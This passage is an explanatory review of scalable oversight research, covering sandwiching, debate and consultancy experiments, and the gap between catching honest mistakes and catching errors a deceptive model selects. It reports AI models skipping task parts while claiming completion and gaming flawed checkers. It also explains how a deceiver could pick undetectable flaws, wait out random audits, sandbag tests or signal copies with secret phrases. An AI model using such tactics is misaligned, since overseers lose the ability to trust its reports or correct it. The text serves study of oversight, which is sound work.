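# Cooperative and adversarial models in scalable oversight experiments

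## What oversight experiments test, and who plays the unreliable expert

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks where the systems know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Developers steer language models largely by asking people which outputs are good, which works only while people can tell. Someone with no medical training can see whether an answer about a drug is clear and polite, but usually can't see whether it is right. As models take on harder work, supervisors more often approve answers without knowing whether they contain mistakes or, worse, deliberate deception.

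Researchers study the problem by analogy. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explained that they did so because no system yet outperformed people broadly. That reason has weakened as models have improved, but experimenters also need to know the right answers to score the decisions of an overseer (the person or weaker model that checks, judges or trains the model), and nobody knows those answers where a model is ahead of everybody. The experiments therefore recreate the gap on a small scale by pairing an overseer with an expert who knows more, on questions that somebody else can mark.

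The expert has to be unreliable, or there would be nothing to test. Experimenters make it unreliable in very different ways, and their choice of method limits what the results can show about a model that deliberately misleads.

### Sandwiching

The basic design comes from a blog post by Ajeya Cotra (2021). *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed picking a task on which a model's ability lies between that of experts and that of a less capable group, and called this "sandwiching" the model. The less capable group must get expert-quality work out of the model by whatever means they can devise, such as splitting the problem among many people or training other models to explain the technical terms. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and then people who cannot program try to match the result. In another, the people overseeing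 an English–French translator know only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other.

The non-experts may not get help from the experts while they work, because they represent future overseers who will have no experts to ask. Bowman and colleagues extend the ban to anything the experts have already written, so non-clinicians trying to get sound medical advice out of a model could not open a medical textbook. A commenter on Cotra's post wanted experts and their data kept completely out of the training process. Cotra agreed and replied that the post should have stressed this more.

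In the design Bowman and colleagues describe, non-experts work in an inner loop, adjusting their approach until they are convinced that the model does the task properly. Experts then grade the outcome by comparing it with a model trained under their own supervision, and an outer loop repeats the whole exercise with a revised method. The goal is a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, before anyone sees a grade. An experiment can also replace the expert graders with the answer key of an existing multiple-choice test, as Bowman and colleagues did in their own trial of the design. This is much cheaper but gives up the comparison with what an expert could have got from the same model.

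Sandwiching experiments rely on Cotra's working assumption that a technique that lets weaker overseers match stronger ones, across several subjects and skill levels, has a good chance of still working once the model surpasses the best humans. This seems reasonable for a gap in knowledge. It is less obvious for a change in the model's aims, because sandwiching controls how much each party knows but not what the model aims to do.

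### Debate and consultancy

Sandwiching settles who takes part. How they talk to each other is a separate choice, and two protocols recur through the experiments.

The older is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who wins. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and the system trains by repeatedly playing against copies of itself. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to be able to settle the last point in the chain,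 without knowing every consideration that bears on the trip.

In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) instead assigned the two sides opposing answers, one of them correct. One side in every debate therefore argues for a wrong answer, and the experimenters can measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer.

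They compared debate with a protocol called consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The answer is assigned at random, with even odds of being correct, so a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, the same as random guessing.

In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposed a variant in which the AI picks its own answer and is trained to be as convincing as possible. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used the same name in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), but without the training. They ran ordinary consultancies and kept the ones in which the assigned answer matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. They also defined open debate, in which one debater argues for its preferred answer and the opponent gets the other. The change from assigned to open matters a good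 deal for reading the scores, because if an open consultant picks the right answer nine times in ten, a judge who always agrees scores 90% without providing any oversight.

### One question under both protocols

Many of these experiments draw their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about stories and articles averaging some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers had read the whole text. To find the hard questions, Pang and colleagues gave five other readers 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more seconds to answer. The hard subset, about half the total, contains the questions that most of these readers got wrong but for which readers with unlimited time settled on a single answer.

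The dataset suits oversight experiments because an experimenter can create a knowledge gap by hiding the text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories, so judges could not answer the questions from general knowledge. They also cut the four options to two: the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor. The answer key is imperfect, and even careful readers with no time limit agreed with it on only 89.1% of the hard questions, so a judge who scores below 100% has not necessarily failed.

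In their debates each side could write 750 characters a turn, up to 250 of them verified quotation from the story. A consultant got double both allowances. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and could stop at any time. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving the penalty aside, a judge at 99% on the right answer scores about −0.01, one at 50% scores −1, and one who leans the wrong way, with 40% on the right answer, scores −1.32. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence.

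One of their questions is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy farce "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues chose to show this question because debate led the judge to the truth and consultancy did not, so it illustrates the protocols but isn't evidence of how often either works.

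In the debate, which had human debaters on both sides, the debater for B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". The debater for A quoted a report that police had found two Cuban agents with a cache of arms, and that the agents blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The judge overlooked the mention of arms in A's quotation and first put 70% on B. A protested, and showed that Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. A then cited the passage in which Pashkov leaves in a stolen car an invoice he stole from the Cubans, and pointed out that all of this happens after the conversation B kept quoting. The judge ended at 99% for A.

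In the consultancy the lone expert, again a person, had to argue for B. He used the same line about disturbances and supplied long, accurate quotations. The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest debater would cite in favour of A. The consultant mentioned the arrest of the Cubans but called it a tough sell. He had already quoted Pashkov pocketing the invoice but never quoted him planting it, although one of his excerpts starts only about thirty words after that passage. After eleven speeches the judge settled on 60% for B, remarking correctly that the consultant might be hiding evidence. This omission was the consultant's most effective move, and a judge who cannot see the story is unlikely to notice an omission unless an opponent points it out.

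### RLHF and the models at hand

When a model plays the expert, its earlier training affects how it behaves. A language model is first trained to predict text, and after that stage it continues whatever text it receives. Cotra's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which seemed to have learned a great deal about medicine but would imitate a random internet user when asked for health advice. Companies want an assistant, so they train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Developers use RLHF to make models helpful, harmless and honest, so most models available to researchers have been through it.

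Scalable oversight is also meant to fix a problem with RLHF. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training rewards whatever sounds true. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this problem. One person faces one expert whose answers they cannot check, and the expert is dishonest because of instructions, whereas RLHF might produce dishonesty by accident.

A model trained to be honest may be bad at lying. Kenton and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, since every model they used as a debater or consultant had been trained with RLHF for honesty, among other qualities. They suggest repeating the work with helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual harmlessness training.

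### Who plays the unreliable expert

Researchers worry most about a strategic deceiver, a model that misleads its overseer for an aim of its own and chooses when and how to do so. Kenton and colleagues describe one form, scheming, in which an AI performs well during training in order to gain power later. Cotra acknowledged as a weakness that the projects in the 2021 post were not designed to expose a model of this kind. Experimenters generally have to use stand-ins, which fall short of a strategic deceiver in their aims, skill at deceiving, freedom to choose when to lie, and knowledge of the overseer. The freedom to choose when to lie is easy to underrate, because a model that has it can answer ninety-nine questions truthfully and then be believed when it lies on the hundredth.

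The mildest stand-in for an unreliable expert is a cooperative model, one trained to help. It can be wrong often, and confidently, but it does not aim to mislead or choose which questions to get wrong, and its errors arise regardless of whether the overseer will notice them. If asked for evidence against its own answer, it will generally try to supply it. It uses any skill in argument, and anything it learns about the overseer, to explain. However, models trained on human ratings tend to repeat a user's opinions back to them, a habit known as sycophancy, so even a cooperative model's mistakes may lean towards what the overseer already believes.

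When an experiment assigns dishonesty, the judge faces a real falsehood. The person or model defending it does so because the instructions require it, and aims only to win the round. A practised human debater may be very good at this, while a model trained to be honest may give itself away. Neither chooses when to lie. The experiment assigns wrong answers at random, including hopeless ones that a strategic deceiver would avoid, and the judge can know in advance that the chance of a lie is 50%, which no overseer of a real system knows. Human debaters can come quite close to what a real deceiver might know about its overseer. In Michael and colleagues' study, they saw the judge's probabilities after every turn, also served as judges, and met to discuss which tactics had worked. A prompted model usually has only the transcript and its instructions.

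In some experiments, the unreliable expert is a model trained to win the judge's approval. The experimenters reward it whenever the judge accepts its answer, whether or not the answer is true. Nobody tells the model to lie, and it may have no aim to deceive. But training reinforces whatever persuades the judge, so the errors that remain are the ones this judge tends to miss. Such a model may therefore mislead the judge more effectively than an expert who is assigned to lie but has no experience with that judge. Its skill depends on what it learned in training, and it misleads wherever misleading was rewarded rather than waiting for a particular opportunity.

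The closest imitation of a strategic deceiver is a model that researchers train to mislead, for instance by slipping flaws into its work while passing inspection. Its purpose comes from training, so no instruction in the conversation reveals it. But the experimenters still chose that purpose, which is usually narrow, and they often choose what triggers it. How well the model hides its deception, and how much information it has about the checks it will face, also depend on the training. A strategic deceiver would have to work these things out for itself, and might find methods that its overseers had not thought to train for.

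Terms like "cooperative" and "adversarial" describe a model's role in an experiment rather than a type of model, and one model can fill several roles. Kenton and colleagues used a single set of consultancy transcripts twice. They first used the full set, in which the model defended whichever answer it was randomly assigned. They then used only the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given anyway.

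## The theoretical argument: honest mistakes and errors selected to escape notice

Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten honest mistakes in a model's work. That rate would carry over to a model that misleads on purpose only if the model chose its errors without regard to the reviewer. Honest mistakes occur whether or not the reviewer is likely to notice them, but a deceptive model has a strong reason to choose errors the reviewer is likely to miss. A training process that rewards whatever wins approval can also select for such errors, even if the model doesn't plan to deceive.

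### A checker that catches nine errors in ten

Take a checker, human or automatic, that catches 90% of errors drawn at random and lets 10% pass. Now give a deceptive model N candidate errors for one piece of work, for example N places in a program where it could put a flaw. Assume that each candidate has an independent 10% chance of passing, and that the model can tell in advance which ones will. It fails only if the checker would catch all N of them, so it finds an error that passes with probability

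P = 1 − 0.9^N.

This comes to 65% for N = 10 and 88% for N = 20. The checker is no worse than before and would still score 90% on random errors.

The model does better still if it can choose to submit honest work. With ten candidate flaws, the checker would catch all of them in 35% of tasks, and the model can do those tasks properly. In the other 65%, it submits a flaw that the checker misses. The checker therefore never catches a flaw, and an overseer who counted only detected errors would conclude that the model makes none.

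All of this depends on how well the model can predict which errors the checker will miss. If it can't tell its candidates apart, it has to choose at random, and its error passes 10% of the time however many candidates it has. A realistic model would fall between perfect prediction and none. Suppose it has a predictor that flags 80% of the errors that would pass, but also 20% of the errors that the checker would catch. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 would pass, and the predictor flags 80 of those. It also flags 180 of the other 900. A flagged error therefore passes 80 times in 260, or 31% of the time, which is three times the rate for random errors. With ten candidates, the model already has at least one flagged error 95% of the time, so more candidates hardly help, and its success rate can't rise above 31% without a better predictor.

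### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats candidate errors as independent, but errors of the same kind tend to be caught or missed together. If a reviewer who misses one rounding error would miss them all, ten rounding errors give the model one chance instead of ten. If ten candidates fall into two such groups, the chance that at least one escapes notice is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, compared with 65% for ten independent candidates.

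Software tests provide a real case. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train models. One of the studies used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a model has repaired a piece of software. An attacker got a repair known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. If attempts were independent, just two would have succeeded on 33% of tasks. Extra attempts presumably helped less than this because some sets of tests have holes and others don't.

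Correlated errors among checkers can also help a deceptive model. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1%, but two checkers with the same blind spots still miss 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI-written safety research. Ten papers may each give evidence that the next model is safe, but if they all share a mistaken assumption, a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident. If a blind spot persists across tasks, a deceptive model that finds it once can exploit it repeatedly.

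Selecting an error also requires having several to choose from. A long program or research report can go wrong in many ways, but a question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer, so a liar assigned to defend it can choose only which evidence to present. A deceiver with a particular aim is limited further, because most of the flaws a reviewer would miss don't serve that aim. The relevant N may therefore be much smaller than the number of possible mistakes.

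Debaters can also choose which questions the judge has to settle. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts from the assumption that people answer all but a small fraction ε of questions correctly. This assumption has to specify which questions it covers. If it covers the questions people ordinarily meet, it doesn't make debate safe, because trained debaters may steer the argument towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. A judge who answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly could then be wrong on nearly every question that decides the debate.

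Irving's proposed remedy is to build the errors into the game. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may overwrite the human's answers, as long as this would affect no more than a fraction ε of questions. In the idealised version, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes get better answers by spending longer on the questions, which would give some idea of the error rate if the distribution of questions is known. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", and it measures how high ε can go before progress stops rather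 than how often people are wrong. A harder difficulty, also raised in the comments, is that the questions relevant to any one problem may be such a small share of all questions that Bob can overwrite every one of them, and then Alice loses even when she is right.

Of the argument's assumptions, developers can do most about the one that the model knows its checker. A model can gain that knowledge by training against the checker or reading about it, or have it because the checker is a closely related model. Developers can keep some checks out of training, change reviewers, or have experts audit a random sample of the work. Suppose an expert who misses nothing audits a random 5% of tasks. If a model slips flaws into 65 tasks out of 100, there is about a 4% chance that none of the flawed tasks will be audited. If it does so only once, the chance is 95%. Random audits therefore work much better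 against a model that misleads habitually than against one that waits for an occasion that matters.

Even a checker's record of catching honest mistakes can become outdated as models improve. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker, working without a reference answer, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. This drop did not require anyone to select errors that would fool the checker, and may have occurred because the stronger model's wrong answers looked more like right ones.

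### How training selects errors without any intent

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the model has no hidden objective.

Simple filtering already has this effect. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 90. Training then removes 80 of those 90 because reviewers marked them down, which leaves 10 errors that reviewers catch and 10 that they miss. Reviewers now catch 50% of the errors instead of 90%, even though the work is much better and contains no more hidden errors than before. Training does real damage once a hidden error earns more reward than honest work, because it then produces more errors of that kind.

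*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically how this happens in RLHF when raters see only part of what a model does. In the paper's main example, an assistant installing software can hide error messages from the user. If the user sees no error message, the assistant may not have tried to install anything, or an installation may have failed and the assistant hid the error.

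Some invented numbers show the incentive. Let an untouched system be worth 0 to the user, a failed installation with a visible message −5, and a failure with a hidden message −6, because the user also loses the warning. A rater who sees no message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the outcome at

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

The rater prefers this apparent value of −0.6 to the visible failure at −5, so training rewards the assistant for hiding the message. Lang and colleagues call the gap between apparent and true value the overestimation error. Here it is −0.6 − (−6) = 5.4. Training would stop rewarding the assistant for hiding the message only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a clean screen conceals a failure, and few people would be that suspicious.

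Lang and colleagues' theorem covers cases in which what happens fully determines what the rater sees. RLHF then favours the policy (the model's way of choosing actions) that looks best to the rater. If that policy isn't actually the best one, it must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways. It may lead raters to overestimate its performance more than they would the best policy's, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice some actual performance to make good work look good, which they call overjustification, as when an assistant clutters its output with needlessly long logs. Neither definition refers to what the model intends.

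The proof assumes that raters compare outcomes by expected value, with some random variation, and Lang and colleagues think real raters would do no better. Raters who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. In small experiments, a training method that accounted for what raters couldn't see improved results. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) as evidence that training under limited human evaluation produces misleading behaviour in practice.

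An unreliable reward doesn't always select for errors, however. Gupta and Joshi distinguish systematic checking errors, which depend on some feature of the answer, from random ones, which depend on nothing in the answer except whether it is right. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors by producing the feature, but random errors give it nothing to learn. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance varies.

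Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance on programming problems. With probability p, they reversed the test results for a whole group of a model's attempts at a problem. On average this multiplies the learning signal by 1 − 2p, before the training algorithm limits the size of its updates. At p = 20%, the average signal shrinks to 60% but keeps its direction. Their main model ended within about one percentage point of normal training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. They redrew the noise each time the model was given a problem, and state that this does not represent persistent blind spots. The result suggests that training can tolerate careless checking, but it has little bearing on a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

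Mistakes that a checker repeats can have a very different effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers to arithmetic problems if they contained a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", performance levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a feature that fooled the checker only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the feature earned and how often the model produced it before training began. To exploit a checker's mistakes, training, like the deceptive model in the worked example, needs access to an error that passes and a fairly reliable signal that it passes.

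Some of these selected errors would fool only the judge used in training. In another case from the survey, a language model serving as judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". A person would reject such an answer immediately. But human checkers also have repeatable weaknesses, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight.

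### Why failures without deception are easier to study

Selected errors of this kind are hard for the original overseer to see, but a better check, such as a sandwiching experiment, can reveal them. A model that has merely learned to look successful has no plan to behave differently when experts are watching, whereas a strategic deceiver might have one and could give good answers on exactly the questions its developers can mark. This is the main reason some safety researchers think failures without deception are easier to notice, measure and study. They still attribute a large part of the risk from misaligned AI to such failures, because being able to study a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

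Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes failures of this sort in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, based mostly on personal experience with difficult tasks. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task, reported that they had finished, and said little or nothing about what was missing. Their write-ups sometimes convinced other models acting as reviewers, occasionally even ones told to look for that exact form of cheating. Yet when the user asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted at once that they had not, which a strategic deceiver would be unlikely to do. Redwood Research attributes the behaviour mainly to flawed rewards on tasks that are hard to grade, and doubts that it reflects deliberate sabotage.

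The same essay gives about a 70% chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. It is much less hopeful about tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Commercial pressure pushes companies to fix the failures that customers notice, so it may act as another filter that leaves hidden failures in place. Patching visible symptoms could even make the remaining failures harder to study.

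### Testing oversight against the worst work it accepts

An oversight method's record of catching honest mistakes may be a poor guide to how well it catches errors selected to escape notice. One response is to produce such errors deliberately. Proponents of adversarial evaluation want researchers to withhold some information from the overseer, then try to build a policy that the overseer rates highly but that the researchers know is bad because of the withheld information. If a determined attempt fails, that is evidence that the oversight works for this model on this kind of task.

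One way to do it starts from a sandwiching experiment. Researchers train the model on a mixture of two scores,

reward = a × (overseer's score) − (1 − a) × (experts' score),

where a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1 this is ordinary training on the overseer's judgement. As a falls, the model gains more from doing work that experts would condemn. The researchers then look at policies whose approval ratings are still within the normal range and ask how bad the worst of them is. If it is terrible, the oversight can't rule out terrible work, even if a model trained in the ordinary way happens to behave well.

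When no experts can grade the real task, researchers need a comparable failure that they can observe. To learn whether a model could hide a security hole in code, they might train it to write code that passes review and then deletes a particular file it shouldn't be able to access. Gaining that access unnoticed is most of the difficulty, so success suggests that the model could do something worse the same way. For forecasts, they could use a past political situation and hide its outcome from the overseer. They could also train two copies of a model to win approval while contradicting each other on something important. If both succeed, the overseer has approved at least one wrong answer.

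Sandwiching still has one advantage over adversarial evaluation. Some methods might make a model more honest without improving its overseer's judgement, and only an experiment that lets the model behave as it normally would can detect that benefit. An adversarial evaluation overrides the model's normal behaviour by training it to cause the failure. That training also makes it less important whether the model realises it is being tested.

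Critics have asked whether results from weak models would apply to much stronger ones. Proponents reply that nobody should extrapolate this way, and that developers should test the model they intend to use in every setting where they intend to use it. This answers the objection but requires a great deal of testing, and the observable failure must still resemble the one that matters. People also have to think of the strategies a deceiver might use. Proponents expect that to remain possible for models somewhat smarter than people, but not indefinitely.

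A more awkward objection is that a model with its own aims might resist the training. It could deliberately underperform during the test to keep developers from finding and fixing a weakness that would be useful to it later. It might also influence how training changes it, a hypothetical ability called gradient hacking. Proponents were asked what would happen if a model used gradient hacking to spoil the tests for gradient hacking. They answered that developers could watch for easier related skills, such as predicting how a given piece of training would change the model's own internals, which should appear first. This reply depends on the skills appearing in that order. Proponents also admit that training can't draw out some behaviours, such as the use of a secret phrase that the model would never produce during training and that tells other copies when to act.

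When oversight relies on AI assistants, collusion also becomes possible. Proponents found counterexamples to every formal test for collusion they devised, but they suggest that people could settle most cases with common sense. Experiments have begun to put parts of the wider idea into practice. For example, *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* varies the strength of adversarial incentives in an environment based on the party game Codenames.

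Debate is an easier way to create an opponent, because its rules already require one side to defend the wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues saw this as an advantage for sandwiching experiments. They argue that even a normally helpful model is likely to show "capable misaligned behavior" in that role, which makes the overseer's task harder and more realistic. They add that prompting only approximates debate, and that the full protocol requires training the two sides with opposing incentives. The difference matters for the selection argument because a prompted debater has not been trained against the judge.

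## Experiments with models that try to help

Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching with open-ended chat rather than debate. People could question an assistant however they liked, and the assistant was often wrong but was not instructed to mislead them. The researchers called this a trivial baseline, and it worked better than they expected.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

The assistant was a helpful-only language model with 52 billion parameters. Participants used it to answer four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. For QuALITY, the model had the whole story in its context, while participants had five minutes, enough to search the text or skim parts of it but not to read it all.

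The data company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group because they did better than the model without help, one scoring 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on timed QuALITY. The results for the other eight were as follows.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
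| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best model-only method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a scoring model picked the version to use. The vote gave more weight to confident participants. The expert figure for QuALITY comes from readers with no time limit.

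Access to the model raised people's confidence as well as their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, it reached 99% on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 errors on MMLU, and 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, were therefore made at 99% confidence. An overseer who acted only on the most confident answers would still have accepted most of the errors.

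Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for overseeing more capable systems. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which showed them which tactics worked, but future overseers won't have this feedback. Removing the two strongest participants made it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had probably encountered the task in training. Finally, the model was not retrained on what participants learned from it, although the full sandwiching design would allow this.

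It is also unclear how much the questioning contributed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A second dataset from the same team had a wider gap, 3.6 against 5.8. Hard questions lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning did harm. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants gained partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

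A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could account for the whole MMLU score. Someone who gets 57.2% on four-option questions might know 43% of the answers and guess the others, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. The model, asked directly, also got 57.2%. If the person replaced each guess with the model's answer, the expected score would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

which is almost exactly what people and model achieved together. The calculation is generous to the strategy, because it assumes that people know when they know something, and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the rest. The same sum for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points below the actual result. Recchia and colleagues likewise found no link between accuracy and length of conversation on QuALITY, where participants could check the model's statements against the story.

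### Which tactics depend on good faith

Participants kept notes on which tactics worked. Nobody in the experiment tried these tactics on a dishonest expert, so any claim about how well they would work on one rests on analysis rather than experimental results.

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model's recall of facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the question. In one dialogue about a property deed, the participant reset the chat, had the model define three kinds of covenant, and then asked which kind a limit on lot sizes would be. This tactic works only if the model is honest, because it relies on knowing where an honest model tends to go wrong. A deceptive model could put a falsehood anywhere. For example, it could swap two of the definitions and reason correctly from them, and a participant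 without a law book would have no way to tell.

Asking for quotations depends less on the model's good faith. On QuALITY, participants could search the story for the words the model quoted, so they could easily catch an invented quotation. They could also look up distinctive words from the model's paraphrases. But a search confirms only that a passage exists. An expert who quotes selectively can pass every such check, as the human consultant did in the Pashkov example when he left out the planted invoice. Bowman's participants at least had the text and could read around a quotation, but they had only five minutes. Someone who asks the expert for passages that support the other answer is again relying on the expert's good faith.

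The reset button cleared the model's memory of the conversation. Bowman and colleagues had noticed that the model tended not to contradict itself, so one mistake tended to shape everything it said afterwards. Participants therefore tested each option as a separate true-or-false statement, with a reset in between, and looked for inconsistencies. This method should catch a deceptive model that improvises its answers, but it would do little against one that can work out the same false story from the question each time.

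Looking for contradictions doesn't catch every honest mistake. One question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. The participant tested two of the options in separate chats, and the model rejected authoritarian leadership both directly and by implication, praising more democratic styles instead. The participant chose democratic leadership. Recchia and colleagues expect this method to fail in the same way against a competent deceiver, or against any model with a consistent false belief.

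When participants pointed out an error, the model reliably accepted the correction and continued from there, but it also accepted corrections that were wrong. This tactic depends on the model's good faith more than any of the others, because the participant relies on the model to repair the rest of its answer. A deceptive model could concede the point and reach the same conclusion another way, and the concession might make it look honest.

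Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a stricter standard, under which a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model answers. For example, if a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organiser can pick requirements at random and compare them with fixed records. If the schedule breaks one of 50 requirements, checking 20 different ones at random will find the error 40% of the time, whatever the model says. Questions that only ask for clarification can guide later checks but add no evidence. By this standard, most of what Bowman's participants did was clarification. Searching for a quotation comes closest to a real check, but it tests the quotation rather than the answer. Few exam questions can be split into parts that a non-expert can verify separately.

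### Getting knowledge out of newer models

Later studies have used much stronger assistants, and people using them often did worse than the models alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

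Cotra's original example of sandwiching was medical advice, where much of a model's accuracy can be lost when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. The models alone, given the full descriptions, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They were no better than the control group at choosing what the patient should do.

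Transcripts suggest that information got lost in both directions, even though the models weren't hiding what they knew. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out details the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often failed to pick it out. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that people finally listed.

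One response is to have the model ask more of the questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a sandwiching experiment in which non-experts had to produce a professional specification for a website. The system split the job into small decisions and used each answer in later questions. Users could choose or rank options, or answer "don't know" or "don't care". A language model then judged what share of the user's intended requirements the finished document met. With GPT-5, that share rose from 50% in ordinary conversation to 67% with this method, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 36% to 55%. The gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was smaller, from 57% to 62%, and a coding tool using the same model reached 60% without asking the user anything.

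Another language model simulated the users in these comparisons. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulator against real interactions and hired one non-expert for ten further cases, in which scores also rose as the conversation went on. But when Bean and colleagues replaced their own participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted the real ones. The method also gives the model considerable power because the model writes the options. A cooperative model will include the option the user would want, but a deceptive one could leave it out, and a user who doesn't know the subject would be unlikely to notice.

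### Trust in a single helper

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people decide when to overrule a single helper, using questions chosen so that participants would know little about them. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, having read a list of the tactics that Bowman's participants recommended. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% alone to 71% after questioning the model, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answer every time.

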